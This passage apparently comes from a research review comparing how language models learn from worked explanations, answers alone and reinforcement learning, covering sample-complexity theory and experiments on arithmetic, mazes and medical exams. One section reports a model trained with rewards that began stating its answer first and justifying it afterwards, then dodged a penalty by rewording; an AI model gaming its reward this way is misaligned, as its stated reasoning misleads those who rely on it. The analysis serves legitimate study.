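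Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, showed that the number of examples needed does not depend on *T* when steps are available, removing the dependence that remained in earlier results. Without steps, the number can grow with *T* at essentially any rate from zero to linear, so the benefit of steps depends heavily on the problem. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) settled how many examples learning from full traces requires in the worst case, which is no more than learning to predict a single token requires.

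The method behind that last result takes an impractical amount of computation. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) matches the result for two-symbol alphabets with a simple method that trains several predictors on random resamples of the data and has them vote on each token. Ordinary fine-tuning trains only one model, and for a single predictor the factor of log *T* is sometimes unavoidable.

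Language models choose their tokens partly at random, and Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) extended the theory to random rules in *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*. Up to a constant factor, answer-only training never needs more than *T*/ε times as many examples as training with steps to a somewhat stricter accuracy, where ε is now the error in the predicted probabilities. For one simple family of rules that read the last *d* tokens and write *d*² steps, training needs about *d*²/ε examples without the steps and at most about *d*/ε with them.

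| Theorem | Main assumptions | From answers alone | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wies and colleagues | Recurrent network; a correct label for every sub-task; each sub-task depends on only a few earlier results | No fast algorithm can learn some of these problems, under standard assumptions in cryptography | Examples and updates grow polynomially with problem size |
| Wen and colleagues | Parity; simplified transformer; limited memory; fixed number of passes | Examples grow exponentially with *k* | Examples grow almost in proportion to *n* |
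| Joshi and colleagues | One fixed rule, among the candidates, writes every token | Up to about *Td* | At most about *d* log *T* |
| Hanneke and colleagues | The same, with finite *d* | Any growth with *T* up to proportional | No growth with *T* |
| Doron-Arad and colleagues | One fixed random rule, among the candidates, writes every token | At most about *T*/ε times as many as with steps | Never more than from answers alone |

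These are mostly worst-case results, and needing fewer examples may not be the main benefit. For a finite set of rules, Joshi and colleagues guarantee the same accuracy from the same number of examples, with or without steps. With a million candidate rules, 673 examples are enough either way for an error rate of 5% with 95% confidence. But finding a rule that fits the answers can take far longer than finding one that fits the steps, and Joshi and colleagues consider this difference in computing time perhaps the biggest advantage of training on steps.

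### A test with small models

*Show Me How It's Done* (Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on T5 models with 60 million to about 3 billion parameters. One task used nested operations on lists, such as finding the minimum of a list in which one entry is the maximum of another list. The questions were 50 to 100 tokens long, and each answer was a number from 0 to 29. The other task used only sums and kept just the last digit of each.

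The short explanations gave the result of each inner operation. The medium ones also repeated the numbers involved, and the long ones described the operation in words. All the models below trained on 98,000 questions.

| Task | Parameters | Answer-only | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed operations | 60 million | 65.1% | 70.6% | 82.2% | 87.8% |
| | 220 million | 65.3% | 97.2% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
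| | 770 million | 65.9% | 98.7% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| | 3 billion | 65.8% | 98.9% | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| Last-digit sums | 60 million | 11.3% | 11.3% | 57.6% | 75.7% |
| | 220 million | 11.2% | 98.1% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| | 770 million | 10.9% | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| | 3 billion | 11.0% | 98.3% | 99.1% | 99.5% |

A model 50 times larger did no better when trained on answers alone. On last-digit sums, every answer-only model scored about as well as guessing. This task is closely related to parity because the answer is the last digit of the sum of all the numbers. Li, Liu and colleagues count such modular addition among the problems that are easy to solve in parallel, so the answer-only models probably failed because the solution was hard to learn. However, the models trained on explanations also wrote out their steps during the test, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of better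 learning from that of extra computation.

The size of the steps also mattered. With a short explanation, the model has to find the right numbers and combine them before it writes each result. The smallest model could not learn to do this for last-digit sums, but it improved when the explanation copied out the numbers.

Explanations also reduced the number of questions needed for mixed operations. The 770-million-parameter model scored 66.1% after training on 2,000 questions with medium explanations, compared with 44.9% after training on 2,000 questions with answers alone. Training on 98,000 questions with answers alone produced about the same score as the 2,000 with explanations. Because the explanations repeat most of the numbers in the question, the smaller training set probably contained at least as much target text as the larger one.

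The same model, trained on all 98,000 questions with medium explanations, scored 91.2% on lists of 100 to 200 tokens, compared with 63.5% for answer-only training. But when Ballout and colleagues trained models on numbers from 0 to 9 and tested them on numbers up to 29, explanations raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score only from 30.4% to 31.6%. The models had learned a procedure they could repeat more times but could not apply to numbers outside the training range.

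### What this predicts for exams

The theory predicts large gains on exam questions that require several dependent calculations, and the gains of more than 40 points that Zhu and colleagues found on arithmetic fit this prediction. It predicts small gains on questions that test a single fact, such as which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy. These questions are close to the case where *T* is 1, in which the answer is the only step and training with steps is the same as training on answers. An explanation of the scurvy answer might teach facts that help with other questions, but that is a different mechanism from splitting up a calculation.

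Most of these theorems describe models that write the steps before the answer, so they do not explain the eight-point average gain in Wadhwa and colleagues' small student models, which were trained to give the answer first. The measure in *CoT Information* is more flexible because it treats the steps as extra evidence about the right rule and does not specify where they appear.

Explanations in ordinary language also break several of the assumptions. Wies and colleagues require a correct label for every sub-task and leave open how much a few labels would help, but explanations written for people often skip steps the reader can fill in. Many of the theorems assume that the question determines every token of the solution, although two good tutors would explain the same answer in different words. Doron-Arad and colleagues allow for random variation but still assume that the explanations come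 from a rule the learner could adopt.

That assumption fails when the teacher writes with hindsight, as in Su and colleagues' study of dementia, or when the student is too weak to reproduce the teacher's reasoning. Altabaa and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case in which the candidate rules can fit every answer but never the steps. Choosing the rule that best fits the full solutions then gives no guarantee, while ordinary training on answers still works. The losses among the smallest students in earlier experiments may be a milder form of this problem.

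Real explanations seem to have some of the structure that the theorems assume. Wen and colleagues found that Qwen2-7B concentrated its attention on fewer tokens when reading worked solutions from GSM8K than when reading the same questions with only the answers. This suggests that each step depends on only a few earlier items, although attention patterns are indirect evidence.

In medical explanations, the answer may depend much less on the steps. The guarantee from Wies and colleagues adds up the error rates of the steps, so three steps that are each wrong 2% of the time lead to a wrong answer at most 6% of the time. But Jiang and colleagues' student model answered 76% of its medical questions correctly, even though another model found factual errors in about half of its steps. If each answer had depended on every step, the student should have scored much lower.

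## Do explanations add knowledge, regularise training or only teach a format?

Explanations sometimes help with questions that need no calculation, and splitting a calculation into steps cannot explain this. Explanations may supply facts and rules that the model can reuse (the knowledge hypothesis). The extra text may keep the model from fitting accidental details of its training examples (regularisation). Or explanations may only show the model a format for its responses, which brings out abilities it already has (elicitation).

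The three hypotheses make different predictions. In mathematics, there is strong evidence that explanations teach a format and elicit abilities the model already has. The best evidence that they regularise training comes from a task unlike an exam, and the hypothesis that they add knowledge has not yet been tested directly on exam explanations.

| Hypothesis | Where the gain should be largest | Effect of false statements in the explanations | What should let answer-only training catch up |
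|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | New questions that need a fact stated in training | The gain disappears or becomes a loss | The same facts from another text |
| Regularisation | Small training sets that the model sees many times | Little change | Fewer passes through the data, or another regulariser |
| Format and elicitation | Models that have the ability but don't use it | Little change | A prompt or a few examples that show the format |

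### Facts that carry over

Suppose a training explanation includes the fact that a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy. If the model learns this fact, it should do better on other questions about scurvy but not on questions about malaria. The explanation might also include the reason vitamin D is the wrong option, which could help with a question about rickets.

To test this, researchers could sort the held-out questions by whether any training explanation states the fact they need. They would then compare the gain over answer-only training in the two groups:

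$$K = (S_E^{\text{stated}} - S_A^{\text{stated}}) - (S_E^{\text{unstated}} - S_A^{\text{unstated}})$$

If explanations add knowledge, *K* should be well above zero. If they instead regularise training or teach a format, they should help both groups about equally, leaving *K* near zero. The answer-only scores matter because a question and its answer can also state a fact.

The closest experiment uses invented facts, which no model could have learned earlier. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o outline 100 fictional events, then write questions and documents about them, including news articles and blog posts. They tested models only on questions that GPT-4o could not answer without the documents. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the documents for two-thirds of the events, mixed with ordinary web text, and gave it four-option questions about all the events.

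| Questions | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,984 about events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 |
| 1,052 about events left out | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 |

The model gained almost as much on events it had never read about as on events it had. This half-point difference corresponds to *K*, and chance could shift it by about three points either way. Training on web text alone produced no such gain, so the fictional documents caused the improvement, but mostly not by stating the facts needed to answer the questions.

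The model also seems to have learned to rule out implausible options. One question asks who discovered an invented phenomenon called the Waterfall Whisper, which belongs to an event left out of training. Only one of the four options, Thomas Bright, is a person. The model chose "tie" before training and Thomas Bright afterwards. Nearly a third of the questions also contained the option "Western and Eastern", a by-product of the automatic method for choosing wrong answers. More than a quarter of the newly correct answers came from questions where the model had chosen that option before training. Anyone who had tested only the events in the training documents could have mistaken the whole 13.4-point gain for new knowledge.

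There are some signs that the model learned facts too. Accuracy rose further when the training documents covered every event. Training on bare lists of the facts helped least, even though the model memorised the lists almost perfectly. But there were far fewer lists than documents, so the model saw each list many more times, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the list format from that of repetition. If variety matters, several differently worded explanations of a fact should teach it better than one explanation repeated. This could be one reason why training on up to 30 explanations per question raised a small student model's score on OpenBookQA, while training on a single explanation lowered it.

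Training on a fact may also help only with questions that ask for it in the same direction. Kirchenbauer and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Berglund and colleagues in which models trained on "A is B" failed to learn "B is A". A model trained on an explanation that scurvy is caused by a lack of vitamin C might still miss a question about what a lack of vitamin C causes.

*FictionalQA* shows how to run the test, but it doesn't settle the question for exams because it trains on documents instead of answer explanations and has no answer-only arm. ScienceQA would suit this test well because each of its background lectures serves many questions. Researchers could remove some lectures and all their questions from training, then see whether the gain from explanations shrinks on those topics.

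Rules are harder to test than facts, because a model can repeat a rule and still apply it in the wrong cases. *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026) argues that ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions mostly teaches which words and methods occur together. It illustrates this by asking models whether the Pythagorean theorem applies to a triangle with a given angle. Some versions of the question mention a "right angle" even though the given angle is not 90 degrees, and a model that associates the phrase with the theorem can then answer wrongly. Worked solutions may do little to prevent this mistake, since they usually show a theorem used where it holds.

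Stating a rule outright in training responses can change how widely a model applies it. In an experiment from *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), a model trained on maths solutions with boxed final answers mostly did not box its answers to other kinds of questions. When the researchers began each training response with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the boxing spread to those questions too. The rule in this experiment concerned only layout.

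### Explanations as regularisation

A model with billions of parameters can memorise a few thousand training answers and learn patterns that hold only by accident. It then keeps improving on the training questions while getting worse on new ones, which is called overfitting. Regularisation is any change to training that limits overfitting. In answer-first training, the parameters that produce the answer must also help produce an explanation, which might make it harder for the model to memorise answers.

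In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B to rate how natural, comprehensive and on-topic conversations were. Three language models supplied the ratings and explanations. For each of the three qualities, on each of six sets of conversations, the study compared training on ratings and explanations with training on ratings alone. Each comparison used 10,000 conversations for training and 5,000 for testing. Training with explanations gave a lower test loss in all 18 comparisons, with the loss calculated only on the rating in both cases.

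The models trained on ratings alone often began to overfit after the first pass through the data, and their test loss rose. With explanations, the test loss stayed stable over several passes. Regularisation would explain this, but a simpler possible cause is that a rating makes up only a small part of the training loss next to a long explanation, so the model may learn it more slowly and overfit later. The researchers list a single learning rate for all their training. Giving the ratings-only model a lower rate would show whether the explanations did more than slow down the learning of ratings.

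The explanations also helped before most of the overfitting began. After one pass through a mixture of all six datasets, the mean squared error for naturalness, averaged over seven test sets, was 0.0124 with explanations and 0.0179 without. The model sees every example for the first time during this pass and has little chance to memorise any of them, so at least part of the gain must come from something other than preventing harm from repeated examples.

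To see whether the content mattered, Shah and colleagues replaced the explanations with several kinds of random text:

- Random dictionary words gave little or no benefit, and on several test sets the results were slightly worse than with ratings alone.
- Words drawn at random from all the explanations gave better results than ratings alone.
- Words drawn only from explanations of the same rating did better still.
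- The original explanations did best.

The second result is the best evidence for regularisation, because those words helped despite having no connection to the particular conversation or its rating. But if any noise would do, the dictionary words should have helped as much. Words taken from the explanations may also have familiarised the model with the vocabulary of the task. The third kind of text contains information about the rating, much like the lists of key words that helped Wadhwa and colleagues' answer-first students even in shuffled order.

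Two further checks suggest most of the detail in the explanations was unnecessary. Explanations of 25 to 50 words worked about as well as those of 150, probably because most began with their conclusion. Explanations of the rater's confidence helped about as much as explanations of the rating itself, although the two kinds probably share many words.

The researchers also measured how certain the model was at each layer. They used entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens:

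$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy was higher in layers 26 to 31 of 32 in the models trained with explanations, but slightly lower in the last layer in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Shah and colleagues interpret the higher entropy to mean that these models consider more possibilities before they decide. However, a model trained to write only ratings can rule out ordinary words early, while a model that also writes explanations has to keep them available. That difference alone would raise entropy in the middle layers without any deliberation. Wadhwa and colleagues' probe gave contrary evidence, since their answer-first student settled on the correct option at an earlier layer than the answer-only student. The two studies measured different things, but together they give little support for the idea that explanations make a model decide later.

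The gain also carried over to other datasets. For naturalness, models trained with explanations had lower error in 45 of 49 combinations of training and test set, equal error in one, and higher error in three.

Explanations could be more useful for learning to rate conversations than for learning to answer exam questions. Ratings lie on a scale and are partly a matter of opinion, so a student model may easily memorise the quirks of individual ratings, whereas an exam question normally has one correct answer. The ratings treated as correct also came from the same models as the explanations, so the student could score better by learning how those models judge conversations, which would not help on an exam.

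### What deliberately wrong explanations teach

If explanations mainly teach a format, wrong explanations should work almost as well as correct ones. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested this on questions about lists of facts. A typical question lists one man's jobs with their dates and asks where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University. A program wrote a short trace for each training question, naming the type of time relation and the relevant fact. In a second version, the trace named the wrong relation and the wrong fact, but the answer was still correct.

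Training on the wrong traces did not consistently lower accuracy. After this training, Llama-3.2-1B wrote that it needed a fact about the Royal Air Force College Cranwell, then correctly answered that the man had worked at the History Museum of Armenia. That answer cannot have followed from the trace, so the model probably found it directly in the list, as the answer-only model did. Training on answers alone raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 6.4% to 60.3%, so these questions did not require a written explanation.

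A companion study, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), used the same questions to compare more kinds of text. The researchers trained four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, summaries of those traces, explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing the trace and the answer, and the short traces written by the program. Training on the full DeepSeek-R1 traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models. Training on the program's traces gave the lowest accuracy for all four, whether the traces were correct or wrong.

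Correctness therefore mattered less than the kind of text. Yet 100 people who rated the texts found R1's traces the hardest to follow and the program's correct traces the easiest. The longer traces may help by giving the model more room to compare dates before it answers. They may also contain more useful information than a summary, so their advantage does not show that the content is irrelevant. The comparison with the program's traces is also less exact because R1's traces covered only training questions that R1 had answered correctly.

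Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, went further by removing any link between trace and question. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes, using a record of a search algorithm's steps as the trace. Models trained on correct traces clearly beat models trained on solutions alone. Models trained on traces swapped between mazes did about as well as those trained on correct traces, and better on some unfamiliar kinds of maze.

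These models had no earlier training, so the traces cannot have brought out an existing ability. A trace from another maze also contains no information about the path through this one. The benefit must therefore come from some mixture of regularisation, general familiarity with mazes and the extra computation that a model gets from writing before it answers. This result fits poorly with the theory that models learn from the steps, which predicts no benefit from steps unrelated to the answer, but solving a maze is very different from answering an exam question in ordinary language.

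### Ten examples

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, ran a similar experiment on mathematics, including questions from China's college entrance exam, the Gaokao. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes on ten examples per test and corrupted the examples in several ways.

| Ten training examples | Gaokao questions | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 37.5% | 37.8% |
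| Correct worked solutions | 68.1% | 64.0% |
| Worked solutions with wrong answers | 63.1% | 62.6% |
| Steps in the wrong order | 57.1% | 52.4% |
| Solutions with garbled characters | 59.5% | 51.6% |
| Mismatched solutions | 48.3% | 46.7% |
| Answers only | 11.2% | 8.3% |

Ten solutions cannot teach a model much mathematics, so most of the 26-point gain must come from abilities it already had. Solutions with wrong answers produced 94% of that gain. Using thousands of examples did not raise the score above what ten per subset achieved, which also fits the format hypothesis, since a model needs to learn a format only once.

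The content still mattered. Shuffled or garbled solutions produced only a little over half of the gain, and mismatched ones about a third. On one test, MATH-500, the mismatched solutions lowered the score from 54.2% to 48.4%. Yu and colleagues describe another study in which disrupting an explanation's structure did more harm than corrupting its content. A wrong number at the end of a solution apparently does little harm, but a model learns less from steps that don't follow from each other.

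After fine-tuning on answers alone, the model's score on the grade-school problems of GSM8K fell from 59.4% to 2.6%. It probably learned to reply with a bare answer, which stopped it from working through problems it could otherwise solve, since seeing ten correct answers is unlikely to have made it forget arithmetic. The gap between 64.0% and 8.3% therefore combines the effect of training with the effect of writing out the solution in the test.

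The baseline is also uncertain. Yang and colleagues report that the same untrained model scored 21.6% on a set of college mathematics problems in their main comparison but 37.5% in a separate one. Measured against the higher baseline, training on the shuffled solutions would have lowered the score on that test by almost 16 points.

If the model only needed to learn the format, examples in a prompt might have been enough. Two worked examples raised its score on olympiad problems from 16.6% to 29.8%, but lowered it on GSM8K from 57.7% to 28.1%. The researchers suggest that small models are too sensitive to the content of a prompt. Fine-tuning may be a more reliable way to bring out an ability the model already has.

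Training on ten correct solutions did not help every model. The average over six mathematics tests rose from 24.1% to 46.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but only from 9.9% to 10.2% for DeepSeek-Math-7B. A version that its developers had trained much more extensively scored 37.8%, so DeepSeek-Math-7B evidently needed more than ten examples of a format. Stronger models also gained less on average, and Qwen2.5-32B dropped from 82.0% to 68.6% on GSM8K.

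Format can also explain some gains outside mathematics. Much of Llama 3's improvement on the bar exam came from fewer unreadable responses. *The Imitation Game* (2026) reports that a model's score on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose by 5.5% early in training as the model adapted to the answer format. Its score on MIMIC, the main target task, rose by only 3.3% before levelling off.

### Recall and calculation

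In mathematics, where the model writes out its work, training on explanations brings large, fast gains because it teaches a format and draws out ability the model already has. This does not explain gains over an answer-only model when both answer directly, because answer-only training also teaches the model to give one clear answer. The gain in Wadhwa and colleagues' small student models is better explained by added knowledge, in a loose sense. If the extra text had helped only by regularising training, the added words would not have needed to connect the question to its answer.

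Regularisation better explains why some gains shrink as the training set grows. In the Chinese medical dataset, expert explanations added less once the training data included many more questions with answers alone, and explanations made no difference on the much larger e-SNLI. But extra questions also supply facts, so added knowledge could explain the medical result equally well, and the medical test was too small to rule out chance. None of the three hypotheses explains why FLAN-Alpaca lost 12 points on ScienceQA. Competition between learning the explanation and learning the answer remains a more likely cause of that loss.

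How much each mechanism contributes probably depends on the kind of question. Calculation questions can share a method even when the numbers differ, so a model that already knows the method can benefit from seeing a solution laid out in steps, even if the final answer is wrong. Recall questions test facts, and learning a format can't help a model recall a fact it never learned. A false explanation could also teach the model a mistake that it repeats in the exam.

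Elicitation may also account for much of the gain on MedQA. Jiang and colleagues' student model mostly got better at choosing between answers it already sometimes gave, and its reasoning contained more factual errors than before, so it seems unlikely that it improved mainly by learning medicine. It is less clear how much of the gain in mathematics comes from elicitation. Yu and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning increased the number of problems a model could solve at all, and one in which models combined skills learned from explanations to solve more complex problems.

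The experiments with corrupted explanations used mathematics, mazes and questions whose answers were in the text provided, none of which depends on remembering a fact from training. A medical exam taken without reference material would be a better test of whether explanations add knowledge. Researchers could train one copy of a model on correct explanations and another on explanations with false facts, keeping the correct answers in both. If explanations add knowledge, the second copy should do worse on new questions that need the falsified facts and about as well as the first on other questions. If explanations only regularise training or teach a format, the two copies should score about the same on both kinds of question.

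## Can a model learn its own explanations from answers alone?

Training on "answers alone" can now mean two things. In answer-only training, the model imitates the answer text, so it reads the car question and learns to write B. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasoning and then an answer. A program compares the answer with the answer key, and training makes responses with correct answers more likely. Both methods need only questions and correct answers, but reinforcement learning also produces explanations.

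On medical exam questions, rewarding a model for correct answers has worked about as well as training it on a teacher's reasoning traces. Rewarding correct answers works badly when the model almost never reaches them unaided, which is when supplied explanations are most useful.

### Keeping the explanations that work

Self-training on explanations began with STaR, a 2022 method by Zelikman and colleagues that trains a model on the explanations it wrote that led to correct answers. Suppose a model attempts the car question ten times. In six attempts, it averages the two speeds and chooses C. In three, it divides 240 by 3 and chooses B, the correct answer. In the last, it makes two mistakes that cancel out and also chooses B. Self-training would fine-tune the model on the four responses that end in B. Like Zhu and colleagues' filter on GPT-3.5's explanations, this keeps the response with the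 canceling mistakes and drops questions that the model never answers correctly.

Self-training is closely related to reinforcement learning. Write *J* for the model's chance of reaching the correct answer, averaged over all the explanations it might write, as in the earlier formula for $p(a \mid x)$. If *R* is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the direction that raises *J* fastest is

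$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[R\, \nabla \log p(r, a \mid x)\right]$$

Wrong responses add nothing to this average because their *R* is zero. Each correct response adds the same term as ordinary fine-tuning on it would. Fine-tuning on correct attempts is therefore a simple form of reinforcement learning. Fuller versions collect new attempts after every update and also make wrong responses less likely.

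### Eight attempts at one question

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Distillation*, train medical models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same question. If response *i* has reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where *G* is the number of responses and std is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of every token in a response with a positive advantage and lowers it for a negative one. A limit on each update keeps the model from changing too quickly.

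If the model answers the car question eight times and is right twice, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct response then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

| Correct responses out of 8 | Advantage of each correct response | Advantage of each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
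| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

A rare correct response has a large advantage, but the model learns nothing from a question when its eight responses are all right or all wrong. Developers therefore choose questions of medium difficulty. *InfiMed2* (2026) trains a medical model on image questions and 2,000 text questions in the style of the US licensing exam, and favours questions that the model gets right three to five times in eight.

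The reward also doesn't score individual steps. If a response reaches the correct answer but contains a false statement about a drug, training makes that statement more likely along with the rest. This could be one way a model's answers improve while its explanations get worse. Jiang and colleagues' student model showed that pattern on MedQA, although it learned by imitation.

Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse, because a blind guess among four options is rewarded a quarter of the time. In *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) therefore removed the options from most of their medical exam questions and had GPT-4o judge whether a written answer matched the correct one.

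### Medical exams

In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of training on answers alone. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-3B on the same 10,178 MedQA questions, for ten passes each. One copy learned to reproduce the answer letters, and they tried three learning rates to give it a fair chance. The other wrote its own reasoning and received a reward of 1 for a correct letter, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a response in the wrong format.

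The two copies scored about the same on 1,273 new MedQA questions, but the copy trained with rewards scored about 8 points higher on 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the copy trained by imitation relied on shortcuts specific to MedQA. However, that copy could only answer directly, while the other wrote out its reasoning first. As in the diagonal comparison in the earlier table, the copies differed in both their training and how they answered, so some of the 8 points may come from the extra computation during the test.

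The model's explanations were also less useful than they looked. Partway through training, it began to open its reasoning with statements such as "The correct answer is C" and justify the choice afterwards. Its responses then resembled answer-first targets, even though the format called for reasoning first. When the researchers penalised this habit, the model gave the answer early in other words. Its reasoning later became somewhat fuller again, but on some questions it still gave the answer first, and it never showed signs of checking its own work.

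In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) compared training on rewards with training on supplied explanations. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions from MedQA and MedMCQA. One copy learned to imitate reasoning traces from a larger Qwen3 model, which had up to 20 tries at each question. Only the larger model's correct responses went into the training data. The other copy received rewards for choosing the correct letter. The table shows average accuracy on four medical tests, both with the options and when the researchers removed them and asked for either a short answer or a ranked list of possible answers. Another model judged the answers in those last two formats.

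| Training on multiple-choice questions | Multiple choice | Short answer | List containing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| None, but prompted to reason | 31.2% | 43.4% | 48.5% |
| Imitating the teacher's traces | 39.6% | 48.0% | 57.7% |
| Rewards for correct answers | 39.3% | 46.3% | 40.1% |

On multiple-choice questions, the two methods differ by 0.3 points, and both beat the prompted model by about 8 points. Their much larger gain over the unprompted model is misleading. That model scored 13.4%, which is lower than guessing would score on most such tests, probably because many of its responses contained no readable choice.

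Taveekitworachai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning carries over better to other answer formats than imitation does. Their evidence comes mainly from models trained to write lists. A model that imitated list-style responses scored 10.7% on multiple-choice questions, while those that learned lists from rewards scored between 18% and 22%. Among the models in the table, which trained on multiple choice, imitation did at least as well as reinforcement learning in every format. The imitation model's high score on lists is partly an artefact, because its lists averaged 142 items, many of them repeats, compared with two or three for the model trained with rewards.

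Neither study includes all three kinds of training. Zhang and colleagues left out supplied explanations, and Taveekitworachai and colleagues left out answer-only training. Together, the results suggest that all three methods might produce about the same scores on new MedQA questions, but the studies used different models and versions of the exam.

Training with rewards can also work with few questions. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,200 exam questions, 200 from each of six levels of difficulty. Its accuracy on MedQA rose by as much as 15.5 points, and it matched or beat Chen and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, which started from the same Llama model and also learned from GPT-4o's explanations. The two groups used different questions and rewards, so the comparison is not matched. Training on so few questions still took a lot of computation, because the model wrote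 512 responses in each of 300 training steps, or 153,600 in total.

The choice of questions also mattered. Doubling the number of questions raised average accuracy from 59.0% to 59.9% with MedQA and from 57.4% to 58.8% with MedMCQA. It made no difference with questions that a program had generated from research abstracts. The model soon answered those questions correctly almost every time. Training only on the hardest questions helped on the most difficult test but lowered scores on others.

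A model can also benefit from training on supplied explanations first and rewards second. Chen and colleagues first trained their model on GPT-4o's reasoning for about 20,000 questions, which raised its average on medical tests from 55.4% to 59.8%. Reinforcement learning on about 20,000 further questions raised it to 63.9%. The second gain could come partly from the new questions, but they report that reinforcement learning helped more after training on long reasoning than after training on short reasoning or none.

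### The same questions with fixed explanations

*CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) found a clear advantage for learning from rewards over imitating explanations. Its 2,400 training examples ask for the best explanation of some evidence, such as the likely cause of an event or the rule behind a pattern, and include no medical exam questions. One arm imitated synthetic explanations, and another learned only from rewards for correct answers. A third arm earned extra reward if a judge model found that its reasoning covered the evidence and moved from the evidence to the conclusion.

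| Training | Qwen3-4B: average change on 11 tests | Qwen3-4B: MedQA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: average change on 11 tests | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 35.5% | 0 | 35.8% |
| Imitating fixed explanations | −0.4 | 33.3% | −0.4 | 32.8% |
| Rewards for correct answers | +5.9 | 37.5% | +3.8 | 36.3% |
| Rewards for answers and reasoning | +8.2 | 37.8% | +7.3 | 39.5% |

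Imitation lowered both MedQA scores slightly. The scores are all multiples of a quarter of a point, which implies a test of 400 questions, so Qwen3-4B's gain of 2 points is eight more correct answers.

One test also accounts for most of the DeepSeek model's average gain. Rewards for correct answers raised its score on a set of murder mysteries from 26.4% to 56.4%. Without that test, its average gain falls from 3.8 points to 1.1. Qwen3-4B still gains 4.4 points without the mysteries, so its improvement is broader.

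Salimi and colleagues call this a matched comparison because both arms used the same tasks and response format. Training with rewards beat imitating these particular explanations, but no arm imitated answers alone, so the comparison doesn't show how that would have done. The students could already reason before the experiment, as could those that Kajitsuka and colleagues made worse by training them on a teacher's mathematics. The advantage of rewards over imitation may therefore come partly from letting a capable model keep its own way of reasoning.

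Whether reinforcement learning helped depended on the training questions. When Salimi and colleagues used rewards on a similar number of general reasoning questions instead, average scores fell by 0.8 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.7 for the DeepSeek model. Rewards for correct answers also didn't improve every part of the reasoning. The DeepSeek model considered slightly fewer possible explanations than before, and its reasoning was a little less likely to run from evidence to conclusion. The extra rewards improved both, but they required a larger model to judge every response, so the models in that arm learned from more than the answer key.

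### When imitating the answer works better

Writing out reasoning did not help on the main test in a study of predicting which research ideas succeed. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a research goal and two proposed methods and asked which had scored higher on a benchmark. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a response as correct only if the model picked the higher-scoring method both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

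The researchers had 10,619 training pairs with known winners and two small sets of explanations, 170 taken from research papers and 1,369 written by GPT-5. The table includes two variants of GRPO. DAPO changes how GRPO limits updates and averages over tokens, and Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

| Training | Main test (869 pairs) | Other fields (705 pairs) | Independent test (1,750 pairs) |
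|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the answer | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Rewards only (DAPO) | 72.7% | 46.0% | 65.9% |
| 170 explanations, then rewards (DAPO) | 71.4% | 48.4% | 61.8% |
| 170 explanations, then rewards (Dr. GRPO) | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5's explanations, then rewards (DAPO) | 68.9% | 41.1% | 56.5% |
| 170 explanations only | 37.5% | 29.3% | not tested |

Answer-only training beat the Dr. GRPO model by 4.4 points on the main test, but the Dr. GRPO model led by 3.4 points on other fields and by 4.1 on the independent test. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in medicine, where training with rewards helped more on an unfamiliar exam than on MedQA. Imitating answers may teach a model more of the patterns in one collection of questions, which help only when the test comes from the same collection.

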